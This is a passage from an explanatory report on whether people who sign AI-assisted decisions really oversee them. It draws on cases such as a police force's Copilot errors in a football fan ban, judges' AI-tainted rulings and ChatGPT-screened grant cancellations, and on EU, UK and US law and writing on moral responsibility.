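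| 500–600 Maccabi fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential areas | Mann thinks someone added 400 fans in a casino to a much smaller group |
| Maccabi fans threw people into a river | Someone threw a Maccabi fan into a canal | Disputed: Guildford cited the Dutch police, and the MPs list it among claims that partly came from AI |

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, had influenced the force's assessment, and the MPs agreed. All four claims could serve as background to a case against the fans, and three made the events in Amsterdam sound worse than they were. The bias also affected what the police left out, which their use of Copilot can't explain. They had received intelligence in early September that some people in Birmingham planned to "arm themselves" against Maccabi's fans, yet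 their presentations to the group focused heavily on the risk the fans posed.

The ban also looked likely before the letter of 10 October. On 8 October the national football policing unit told the Home Office that it expected no away fans. The MPs found no conspiracy but couldn't rule out political pressure, since councillors who had campaigned against the match sat on the advisory group. So the force would quite possibly have recommended a ban without any AI. Nobody checked the false material from Copilot because it suited the force's view.

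The group might have caught the errors, but Cooke thought the police had made their case so emphatically that it had "little or no option" but to agree. The MPs were harsher, pointing out that the events in Amsterdam were on the public record and that the group had accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more.

Guildford retired in January 2026 after Mahmood said she had lost confidence in him, The Jerusalem Post reports. His temporary successor, Scott Green, suspended the use of Copilot and promised training, according to The JC. The Independent Office for Police Conduct opened an investigation that month, which includes the force's record keeping and its use of AI, according to IOPC (2026).

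In August the same body told five people that it was investigating their conduct. Three of them (Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member) are being investigated for possible gross misconduct, and two other officers for the less serious misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings, while Guildford may have failed to scrutinise the report. The update, IOPC (2026), says that disciplinary proceedings won't necessarily follow. It also describes the briefing of 24 October as having "underpinned the decision" to ban the fans. The group had first banned them on 16 October, so a disciplinary panel would need to distinguish the information that led to the ban from the information used later to defend it.

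### Judges' orders and humanities grants

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors typical of AI. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had issued an opinion in a securities case that contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had issued an order blocking a state law on diversity programmes that named people who weren't parties and quoted words that weren't in the law. Lawyers in or connected to the cases noticed the errors because they could compare the rulings with the sources.

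Neither judge mentioned AI at first, and Wingate described the problems as clerical errors. Both later explained what had happened in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published in October. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT without permission and against his chambers' policy. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft the order. Both said the rulings had gone out before the usual checks.

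Parties can normally take a judge's signature as a sign that the judge has weighed their arguments, but here it covered text that nobody had properly reviewed. The letters identify the tools and who used them but don't include the prompts or drafts, so the parties can't tell whether the AI only supplied quotations or also influenced who won. Wingate replaced his order with a corrected one and removed the original from the public docket. That prevented people from relying on the false version but made the best evidence of the AI's contribution harder to find.

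The cancellation of US humanities grants left much better records of what someone asked the AI. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, ended more than 1,400 grants in letters carrying the name of its acting chairman, Michael McDonald. Scholarly associations and authors sued, and through discovery obtained documents and sworn testimony from staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body.

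This evidence showed that one staff member, Justin Fox, had given ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked whether each related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). ChatGPT had to begin with yes or no and answer in under 120 characters. The prompt didn't define DEI, and "at all" made a yes more likely. A scholar who received only the letter could not have made either criticism.

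Even so, the prompts can't show how much ChatGPT affected the decisions. The administration had already told agencies to cut spending on diversity programmes, so the staff might have cancelled many of the same grants if they had read the descriptions themselves. As in Birmingham, the people using the AI already knew which answer would be convenient. An investigator could estimate ChatGPT's effect through blind re-decision, by asking people to sort a sample of the same descriptions without it.

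### What recorders add in transport

Airliners carry two recorders because investigators can't rely on anyone surviving to explain a crash. One records data such as speed, altitude and control movements, and the other records cockpit sound. They run whether or not the crew expects trouble, so nobody has to decide which moments are worth recording.

Even with these recorders, someone has to preserve the recording. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines aircraft in January 2024, nobody switched off the cockpit voice recorder in time. It held only two hours of sound and kept running on the ground until it had overwritten the recording of the event.

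The fullest record of a person supervising an AI comes from a fatal road accident. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car that Uber was developing to drive itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel and was supposed to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

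| Time before impact | What the car's data show |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The system detects Herzberg |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | It switches between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object |
| 1.2 seconds | It recognises that a collision is coming, but its design delays any braking for one second |
| 0.2 seconds | It begins to slow the car and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez takes hold of the steering wheel |

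The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it also discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict where she was going. Without the data showing this, investigators would have known only that a car had hit someone while its driver was looking down.

Vasquez told investigators she had been monitoring the system's display. A camera inside the car showed her repeatedly looking down, and records from a streaming service showed that a television programme had been playing on her phone. Her lawyers later said she had only been listening to it. Footage of where she was looking could not show what she took in.

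The board's 2019 report gave Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, poor supervision of its test drivers, and doing too little about their complacency with automation. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Another county charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her position resembles a moral crumple zone, although the data implicate her as well as Uber. Good records showed what both had contributed, but prosecutors still had to decide whom to charge.

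### Which trace revealed the AI's part

In the police and court cases, suspicion began with a false statement that an outsider could easily check. If Copilot had correctly named the Chelsea match, nobody would have asked where the sentence came from, and the force could have kept believing it didn't use AI. Publicly known cases therefore probably overrepresent obvious mistakes. An omission like the employer's letter gives outsiders nothing false to notice, so an investigator needs records made before anyone becomes suspicious.

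| Case | What prompted the inquiry | What revealed the AI's part | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maccabi fan ban | An unusual ban, then a match that never happened | An interview with someone who knew about the search | Notes of the conversation with the Dutch police, and a public date for the Amsterdam query |
| Judges' orders | False quotations and names | The judges' letters | Public copies of the prompts and AI drafts |
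| Humanities grants | A lawsuit over the cancellations | Documents and testimony from discovery | What staff would have cancelled without ChatGPT |
| Tempe crash | A death | The car's own data | What the test driver noticed and understood |

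## Deciding whether the law counts a decision as human or automated

An applicant's access to such records, or to any explanation, depends partly on whether the law treats the decision as a person's or a machine's. Many laws give people extra rights against automated decisions, and a deployer can often avoid the matching duties by having a person approve each one. This approval helps the deployer legally even if the person never changes a decision.

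### How the law rewards a signature

Lawmakers have put people into automated processes both deliberately and by accident. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of more than forty policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Older laws can have the same effect. For example, only certain professionals may write prescriptions, so software that recommends a drug needs one of them to prescribe it.

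Other laws give organizations a reason to involve a person in automated decisions. In the United States, software that supports a health professional usually avoids costly approval as a medical device if the professional can review the basis for its recommendations. A team at Duke University worked with regulators to make sure that its sepsis warning system qualified for this exemption. The exemption depends on what the developer intends, so nobody has to show that a doctor reviews the recommendations. A person who approves decisions can also take on legal liability and make the decisions harder to challenge. Teachers in Houston argued successfully that scoring them with an algorithm violated their right to due process because they couldn't find out how it produced their scores. That argument would have been harder to make if a head teacher had approved each score.

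Crootof and colleagues point out that a deployer can collect these benefits even if the person does the job badly. They also show that whether a person is in the loop depends on which tasks the loop includes. A lift has no human operator if its task is to travel to the requested floor, but it has one if the task includes choosing the floor. In the benefits office, the officer issues the refusal, but if the task includes establishing what the applicant earns, the AI did that part alone.

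### The EU's rule on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises, but the person must still have safeguards, such as a way to contest the decision. Refusing someone a benefit is clearly significant, so the dispute is over whether the refusal was based solely on automated processing.

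Some scholars take the word literally, which would let a deployer escape the rule by giving a human even a nominal role. In guidance that Crootof and colleagues quote, European regulators say that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The overseer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The benefits officer had the authority but read only half a page, so under the guidance the refusal in March probably counts as automated.

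Article 22 also covers only the last step in a decision process. If an AI flags 100 files for close reading, it hasn't refused anyone, even if the flags largely determine who gets a careful decision.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given someone a poor score, and a lender had refused them a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would get an explanation from neither company, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency, which could, would have no decision to explain.

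The benefits office is a single organisation, so a later court could distinguish its case from the earlier ruling. But the court in that ruling worried that deployers could avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision into parts, and a single organisation can do that internally too.

The court didn't set a threshold for "strongly." The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. An officer who overrides 2% of recommendations follows the AI in 980 of 1,000 cases, which looks similar. The office's lawyer could reply that a careful officer would also agree with a very accurate AI, and that withholding the AI's output in the invented experiment lowered the refusal rate only from 31% to 22%. Neither rate matters if the officer looked only at the AI's output, because the decision then draws on the AI completely, whatever the officer would have decided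 alone. The log of opened documents is therefore better evidence here than either rate.

### What the applicant gains

In February 2025 the same court explained what a person can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to their data. Handing over a complex formula wouldn't be enough, but the company didn't have to describe every step. It might be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets must give it to a regulator or court, which then weighs the interests of both sides.

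Such an explanation would help the woman who lost her job in March. The office might have to write, "We recorded that you earn a wage above the limit. If we had recorded that your job had ended, the system would have recommended a grant." She would see at once that nobody had taken account of her employer's letter. If the refusal counts as a human decision, she has only the refusal letter. She still has the general right to a copy of her personal data, which would cover the AI's summary, but the office didn't keep the summary.

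### Uber's drivers

Several drivers took Uber to court in Amsterdam after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said a specialist team had reviewed the cases, and the district court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the appeal court found that the team's part was little more than symbolic. Uber hadn't shown what the reviewers knew or were qualified to judge, and nobody had discussed the allegations with the drivers first. If a deployer keeps no evidence of its reviews, a court may therefore treat them as if they never took place.

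In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber deactivated accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint. The conduct dates from 2018 to 2022 (PPC Land, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026). The authority also found that Uber committed a separate breach by failing to tell drivers about the automated decisions (Hennis, *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, 2026). Uber is appealing, and says that people are now involved and that drivers can challenge a deactivation.

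The fine shows how expensive it can be to have no person involved in a decision, but for the same reason the case can't settle how much an officer must do. On its own, it might even encourage companies to add a person who just clicks to approve. The appeal court's ruling is a more useful guide for the benefits office because Uber did have people it could point to in that case.

Hennis also notes that the duty under Article 22 falls on whichever organisation decides about the person, whether it built the software or bought it. The benefits office can ask the software's developer for test results and documentation, but those can't show that anyone at the office considered a particular file.

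### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act mainly regulates systems rather than single decisions. It classifies the AI systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits as high-risk, and a person's approval of the decisions doesn't by itself remove the systems from that category.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the developer must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, reverse or stop its output. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep the system's logs and tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them. Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft for mentioning competence, training and authority only in its preamble. The final text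 improves on the draft by requiring them in Article 26, but it sets no minimum time per case. A benefits officer could have a well-designed screen, training and a way to reverse the system's output but only three minutes per file, and it is unclear whether "support" includes enough time to use them.

Goldenfein's conference abstract, *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, distinguishes between laws that treat the overseer as a final decision-maker, a system operator or an input to a supply chain. The benefits officer is a final decision-maker under the GDPR but closer to a system operator under the AI Act. The office could therefore meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still have made what the GDPR counts as an automated decision about the woman.

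Article 86 of the AI Act is probably the most useful provision for someone who wants to know where a signed decision came from. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of most kinds of high-risk AI system, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated, so if the woman asked, the office would have to tell her that an AI had summarised her file, recommended refusal and drafted the letter, even if an officer had spent an hour on the case.

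However, the right has a large gap. Under Article 6(3), a system on the high-risk list isn't treated as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including because it doesn't "materially influence" the outcome of decisions. The exemption covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve finished human work, detect departures from earlier decision patterns, or do preparatory work for an assessment. It doesn't cover systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their economic situation.

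The AI in the benefits office recommends refusals on the basis of income, so it almost certainly profiles applicants. If the developer removed the recommendation and sold the rest as a tool that only summarises files, it could argue that the tool's work is preparatory. The summary would still leave out the employer's letter, the officer would still conclude that the woman earned too much, and she might have no right to learn that an AI was involved. In the experiments with product reviews and health information, a summary alone shifted readers' attitudes, which is good reason to reject the developer's argument. But the developer is the first to assess whether the tool is preparatory, and does so before any officer has used it.

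The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. Most companies must comply by December 2027, according to McClune's (2026) opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*. Until then, a person refused a benefit in the EU will mostly have to rely on the GDPR.

### The UK's new test

The UK replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026, but the new articles don't apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. A deployer may now make significant decisions by automated means in most cases, if it tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive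 data such as health records, which many benefit files contain.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, explains the phrase in draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). It lists five criteria, which would apply to the refusal in March as follows:

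| What the person should do or have | The officer in March |
|---|---|
| Review the decision when the review can still affect the outcome | Yes, the officer clicked before the letter went out |
| Be able to influence the outcome | Yes |
| Have discretion and authority to alter the decision | Yes, though a grant meant writing a new letter |
| Have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Unknown without training records |
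| Take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision | Only what the summary contained |

The last criterion decides the case, but its wording is awkward. The guidance refers to the data and factors "on which the decision was based". The AI based its recommendation on the wage, which the officer did consider. Read literally, the criterion could therefore miss every error of omission. The word "relevant" supports a better reading, in which the officer should also have considered the employer's letter.

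One of the ICO's examples supports the same conclusion. A clocking-in system flags an employee for lateness, and a manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. But the manager looked at the attendance data, while the benefits officer looked at an AI's account of the evidence.

The ICO expects a person to apply the criteria to every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because nobody considers the unchecked files. The benefits office pays for 50 hours of review a month, which is enough to read 75 files in full, or 300 if ten minutes on each file's main documents is enough. The other decisions would count as automated, although all 1,000 letters look alike. Chiodo and colleagues argue that the law should recognise degrees of human involvement, and this office shows why a single label for a whole process can mislead. The ICO also tells organisations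 to record how the person was involved.

The ICO found the same mixture in recruitment. According to *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its recruitment report, most employers thought their software only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that they were using it to make solely automated ones. In one case study, software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager knows they should review everyone but concentrates on the green candidates and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts these rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicks to reject each candidate. The people who most need a human decision are therefore the least likely to get one. The same could easily happen in the benefits office, where refusing takes less work than granting.

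The ICO gives employers a choice between involving a person meaningfully in every decision and admitting that the decisions are automated and applying the safeguards. The second option could serve applicants well. Suppose the benefits office refuses 310 of its 1,000 applicants, tells them that an AI decided, and offers each a review by a person. If a fifth of them accept, officers must read 62 files, which takes about 41 hours at 40 minutes each. That is less than the 50 hours they now spend clicking "approve", and the woman with the employer's letter could have someone read it. But people who are ill, busy or afraid of officials may not ask for a review. The office would also need a legal basis for automating decisions that involve health data.

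The ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions isn't final. In November 2026, the regulator's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described it as forthcoming.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a stricter standard. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes its statement that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop'" isn't enough. The committee argues that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Few approvers could prove they met this standard if it were taken literally, since biased writing suggestions influenced even people who accepted none of them. A workable version would require the reviewer to form a view from the evidence, which an office can log. The committee also calls for an AI Bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). These are recommendations,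 and the present law remains Articles 22A to 22D.

### When an official must look further

Data protection tests apply to decisions about identifiable people. The ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv's fans applied to a crowd, so none of these tests would have helped much. Public authorities also have duties under general public law, which apply regardless of how much a person was involved in the decision.

*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) builds on a British case from the 1970s. A newly elected council in Tameside decided to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out its predecessor's plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, but he hadn't found out whether it could manage without them. Lord Diplock considered whether the education secretary had asked himself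 the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary hadn't informed himself adequately.

Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI must inquire into the facts of the case and also take reasonable steps to learn whether the system is suitable and reliable. A benefits office that had never tested its AI's summaries for missing documents would probably fail the second requirement.

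The duty is weaker than it first sounds. In a 2014 case about the reburial of King Richard III, the court held that the authority mainly decides what inquiries to make. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether this standard is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq thinks the standard is adequate, because the more an authority relies on an AI, the more central information about the AI's reliability becomes. If an office had tested its AI badly, Craig's approach would let a judge examine the quality of the test more closely, while the existing standard might treat the test as barely enough.

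The employer's letter raises a slightly different problem because the office already had it, so an Australian case fits better. In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), a minister approved a grant of land without considering a mining company's information about the location of a uranium deposit, which his department had left out of its summary. The High Court held that he was bound to consider that information and had failed to do so. The Chief Justice noted that a minister may rely on a summary, but bears the consequences if it omits a material fact. The same reasoning seems to apply when software writes the summary. Australian rulings don't bind British courts, but British judges have cited this one with approval.

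English law also forbids officials to rubber-stamp someone else's decision. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to extract gravel because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. An office that told its staff always to follow the AI would risk having its decisions quashed for the same reason. Rubber-stamping is harder to prove when an officer agrees with the AI every time without being told to.

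### What US courts will ask an official

A long dispute over the maximum fees that the Secretary of Agriculture had set for livestock dealers in Kansas City led to two US Supreme Court rulings that are in tension. In 1936, the court held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the person who makes such a decision must consider the evidence, although assistants may sift and analyse it first. The dealers later questioned the secretary in court about how much of the record he had read and how he had used his subordinates' work. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the court said he should never have had to answer, because courts shouldn't probe an official's mental processes any more than a judge's.

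An official must therefore consider the evidence, but a challenger usually can't question them about whether they did. When AI drafted the decision, this rule protects the official whose reading of the evidence is most in doubt. But since 1971 courts have allowed questioning after a strong showing of bad faith, or when officials didn't adequately explain the decision at the time. The scholars who challenged the cancelled humanities grants obtained sworn testimony from staff who had used ChatGPT.

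A challenger could also argue that *Morgan* protects the official's thoughts, not the AI's output. The AI produced its summary before the official considered the case, and a log showing that the official never opened a file reveals none of the official's reasoning. Agencies might reply that these records are part of their internal deliberations, which US law also protects to some extent. Courts will have to decide how far that protection covers prompts and AI drafts.

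### "Solely", "final" and "substantially"

US lawmakers have used many phrases for the point at which a decision becomes automated. SSRC's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, a survey of US bills, finds that some prohibit "solely relying" on AI, some require a human to be the "final" decision-maker, and others require "review", "meaningful review" or "involvement".

Suppose an employer screens job applicants the way the benefits office handles claims. An AI system summarizes each application and recommends a decision, and a manager clicks to approve it. That click would satisfy a bill that requires a human to be the final decision-maker. Colorado's 2022 law on facial recognition by government agencies requires "meaningful human review", defined in the text quoted by Crootof and colleagues as review by trained people with authority to alter the decision. If that definition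 applied to hiring, a trained manager's click would probably satisfy it too, because the definition covers who the reviewer is but not how they review the decision.

California's privacy rules are stricter about the work a person must do. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, and businesses must comply with this part from January 2027. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A manager who reads only the AI's summary would not count as involved. An earlier draft also covered technology that was a key factor in a person's decision, but the final version doesn't. The rules therefore don't apply when a manager opens the application, considers it and then follows the AI's advice, however much the AI influenced the manager.

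Colorado's AI Act of 2024 took the broader approach. As first passed, it covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in an important decision, including those that assisted a person and could alter the outcome. That would include the employer's AI even if the manager read the file carefully. Legislators postponed the law in 2025 and have kept revising it, so a deployer should check the current text before relying on that definition.

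New York City's hiring law, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's rules limit that phrase to three cases: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors. The output must also be simple, such as a score, classification or recommendation, so the law may not cover a tool that only writes summaries. Employers with a covered tool must publish a yearly bias audit and notify candidates.

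Each employer judges for itself whether the law covers its tool. In 2024, researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and Data & Society checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits and 13 notices. They couldn't tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because an employer that publishes nothing may have no such tool, or may have decided that its managers make the decisions. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state comptroller reported in December 2025 that its auditors had found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

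## Deciding who is morally responsible

Even if a court decides that the refusal in March was the officer's decision, it may still be unfair to blame the officer. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham explain the usual conditions for moral responsibility with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a drunken captain who wrecks a ship. The captain had a duty to keep the ship safe, and the drinking helps explain the wreck. The captain must also have been capable of acting responsibly and able to know the relevant facts. Someone who meets all these conditions owes other people an account of their reasons.

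The benefits officer had a duty to the applicant, and the officer's click helps explain the refusal. It is less clear whether the officer could have known the relevant facts, because the officer never saw the employer's letter. Rubel and colleagues consider both what a person knew and what they could have found out under reasonable conditions, so the officer's responsibility depends largely on what an officer can reasonably find out in three minutes.

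### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn can do harm for which nobody is responsible. His argument has four steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone has that control. The manual tells the operator what to expect, so the operator answers for normal use and the manufacturer answers for defects. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
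3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, and nobody can read off what a neural network has learned. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. Nobody therefore has enough control over what the machine does to be responsible for it.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer for something it couldn't have predicted or prevented. He also thinks society won't give up such machines, so it has to deal with the gap in responsibility.

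Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Sparrow argues that the programmers aren't responsible if they warned the army that the robot might choose wrong targets, or if it has since learned to make choices they couldn't predict. The commanding officer isn't responsible, because orders influence the robot but don't determine what it does. The robot can't be responsible either, because punishing it would require it to suffer. Sparrow compares such robots to child soldiers, who make their own choices without understanding them well enough to be responsible. He concludes that armies shouldn't use these weapons, because in a just war it must be possible to hold someone responsible for each death.

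Step 3 is doubtful for the benefits office. Its AI doesn't have to keep learning while in use, since the developer can freeze the model and test it before release. Nobody can predict which letter the AI will leave out, but the office can measure how often this happens. Matthias rightly says in a footnote that such a statistic doesn't guarantee against errors, but people are often responsible for a risk without knowing whom it will hurt. A bus company that skips brake checks is responsible for the risk of a crash, even though it can't predict which bus will crash. In the same way, managers who could easily learn that the AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases are responsible for exposing applicants to that risk, even if nobody could have foreseen this particular refusal.

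### What a signature adds

One way to close the gap is to have a person check the machine's work and take responsibility for it. Matthias calls this the "trivial solution" when he discusses an AI that diagnoses lung cancer. He rejects it because the AI is meant for places that have no expert, and if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. This argument doesn't directly apply to the benefits office, which already has officers. But the office uses AI to save their time, and a full check would use up the time saved, so a similar objection applies.

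Sparrow accepts that human approval avoids the problem for a while, but he argues that it comes back when the person depends on information from an AI. He describes fighter pilots who see icons on a screen that a computer has marked as friend or foe. If the computer marks a friendly aircraft as a foe and the pilot destroys it, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible. The officer depends on the AI's summary in much the same way.

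However, the pilot has seconds to decide and can't inspect the radar data, while the officer can open the file. The officer had time to read any one file in full, but not most of them, and nothing marked out the file in March as one to read. The officer's name is on every decision that month. The officer therefore had control over each decision taken alone, but far too little control over all of them together.

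Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, asks whether people could take responsibility for harm an AI causes simply by performing a speech act. If signing a decision is such an act, it might oblige the officer to explain the refusal and help put it right. But the officer didn't know about the employer's letter, and signing doesn't justify blaming them as if they had.

The officer is more clearly responsible for leaving the sentence "I have considered the evidence you sent" in the letter after reading only a summary. The officer could see that the sentence was false without understanding neural networks, and should have deleted it unless the managers had told officers that reading the summary counted as considering the evidence.

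### Blame that lands on the nearest person

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people can blame a human operator for the failure of a system that the operator had limited control over. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human.

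Her main example from aviation is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. One of them pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. The nose then rose so steeply that the computer rejected the angle reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

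French investigators found a combination of causes, but American news outlets focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. Elish points out that under US rules the pilot in command is "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. Regulators also count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. So when a crash results from how the pilot and software interact, only the pilot can officially be said to have failed.

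The benefits office could easily create the same position. If its procedures describe the AI as advisory and the officer as the decision-maker, a mistake caused by something the AI omitted will count as the officer's.

Elish doesn't think this always happens. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses because a software error made it look as if no dose had been delivered. The technicians' only sign of the overdoses was that patients said they felt pain. News reports blamed the computer, partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The officer in March also had no sign of a problem on the screen. But the office didn't keep the summary, so an inquiry would struggle to trace the fault to the AI, and the blame would probably stay with the officer.

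A person in a moral crumple zone may still be at fault. Elish notes that the Air France pilots had enough information to recover from the stall.

### How an organisation can hide its own part

Rubel and colleagues are more interested in how an organisation avoids having to explain itself. They say that an agent, which may be a person or an organisation, launders its agency when it meets five conditions. The benefits office could meet them like this:

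| Condition for agency laundering | How the office could meet it |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent is morally responsible for some domain | The office must decide claims fairly |
| 2. The agent ensures that some process, person or other entity has some causal responsibility in that domain | It has an AI prepare the decisions and an officer approve them |
| 3. The agent ascribes morally relevant qualities, such as relevance, neutrality or reliability, to what that entity does, whether openly or by implication | It tells applicants that a trained officer reviews every claim |
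| 4. Through conditions 2 and 3, the agent obscures the extent of its own causal responsibility in the domain | Applicants don't learn that managers allowed three minutes per file |
| 5. Because of condition 4, the agent fails to account adequately for events in the domain for which it is morally responsible | When the woman complains, the office says only that the officer considered her evidence |

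The fifth condition separates laundering from ordinary delegation. Rubel and colleagues imagine a university department head who wants to abolish a subject without annoying the people who teach it. The head appoints a committee whose members all want to abolish it too, then says the committee decided. This is laundering because the head's real reasons stay hidden. If the head had appointed the committee out of a commitment to democratic governance, there would be no other reason to disclose, so it wouldn't be laundering even if the result were just as predictable. Similarly, an office that says, "We use AI to save time, and officers usually read only its summary," may be treating applicants badly, but it isn't laundering its agency.

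The second condition allows the entity to be a person, so the office can hide behind its officer as well as its AI. The office can do this without intending harm. Rubel and colleagues argue that Facebook laundered its agency when its automated system offered advertisers antisemitic categories of users, whether the company knew about the problem or was merely negligent. They also warn that talking about a responsibility gap can itself be a way to launder agency. Their example is a toy manufacturer that doesn't test whether its learning robot can knock over a toddler, then says nobody could have predicted the injury. An office would be making the same excuse if it never tested its AI's summaries, then said nobody could have known what they would omit.

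Their example of how to avoid laundering is less convincing. In *Loomis*, a Wisconsin judge saw a defendant's scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and imposed a sentence in the maximum range. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because the judge had explained that independent factors supported it. Rubel and colleagues think this kept responsibility with the judge. They concede that the judge may have unknowingly made up reasons for a conclusion that came from COMPAS, in which case the stated reasons would hide the tool's influence.

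### Control without judgement

An approver can have enough time, every document and full authority, and still never think about the criteria behind a decision. Walton, an independent researcher who founded a company that builds AI systems for small businesses, gives the example of a recruiter in the preprint *The Decision No One Authored* (2026). An AI ranks job applicants by how likely they are to become "high performers", a target it learned from the firm's past hiring. The recruiter can override any ranking and the firm can say who approved it, but nobody at the firm ever decided what should count as high performance in this job.

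Walton distinguishes this "answerability gap" from what he calls the attributive gap that Matthias and Sparrow describe, where no human is connected closely enough to the outcome to be responsible. In an answerability gap, several people are connected to the outcome, but none made the judgement others want to hold them responsible for.

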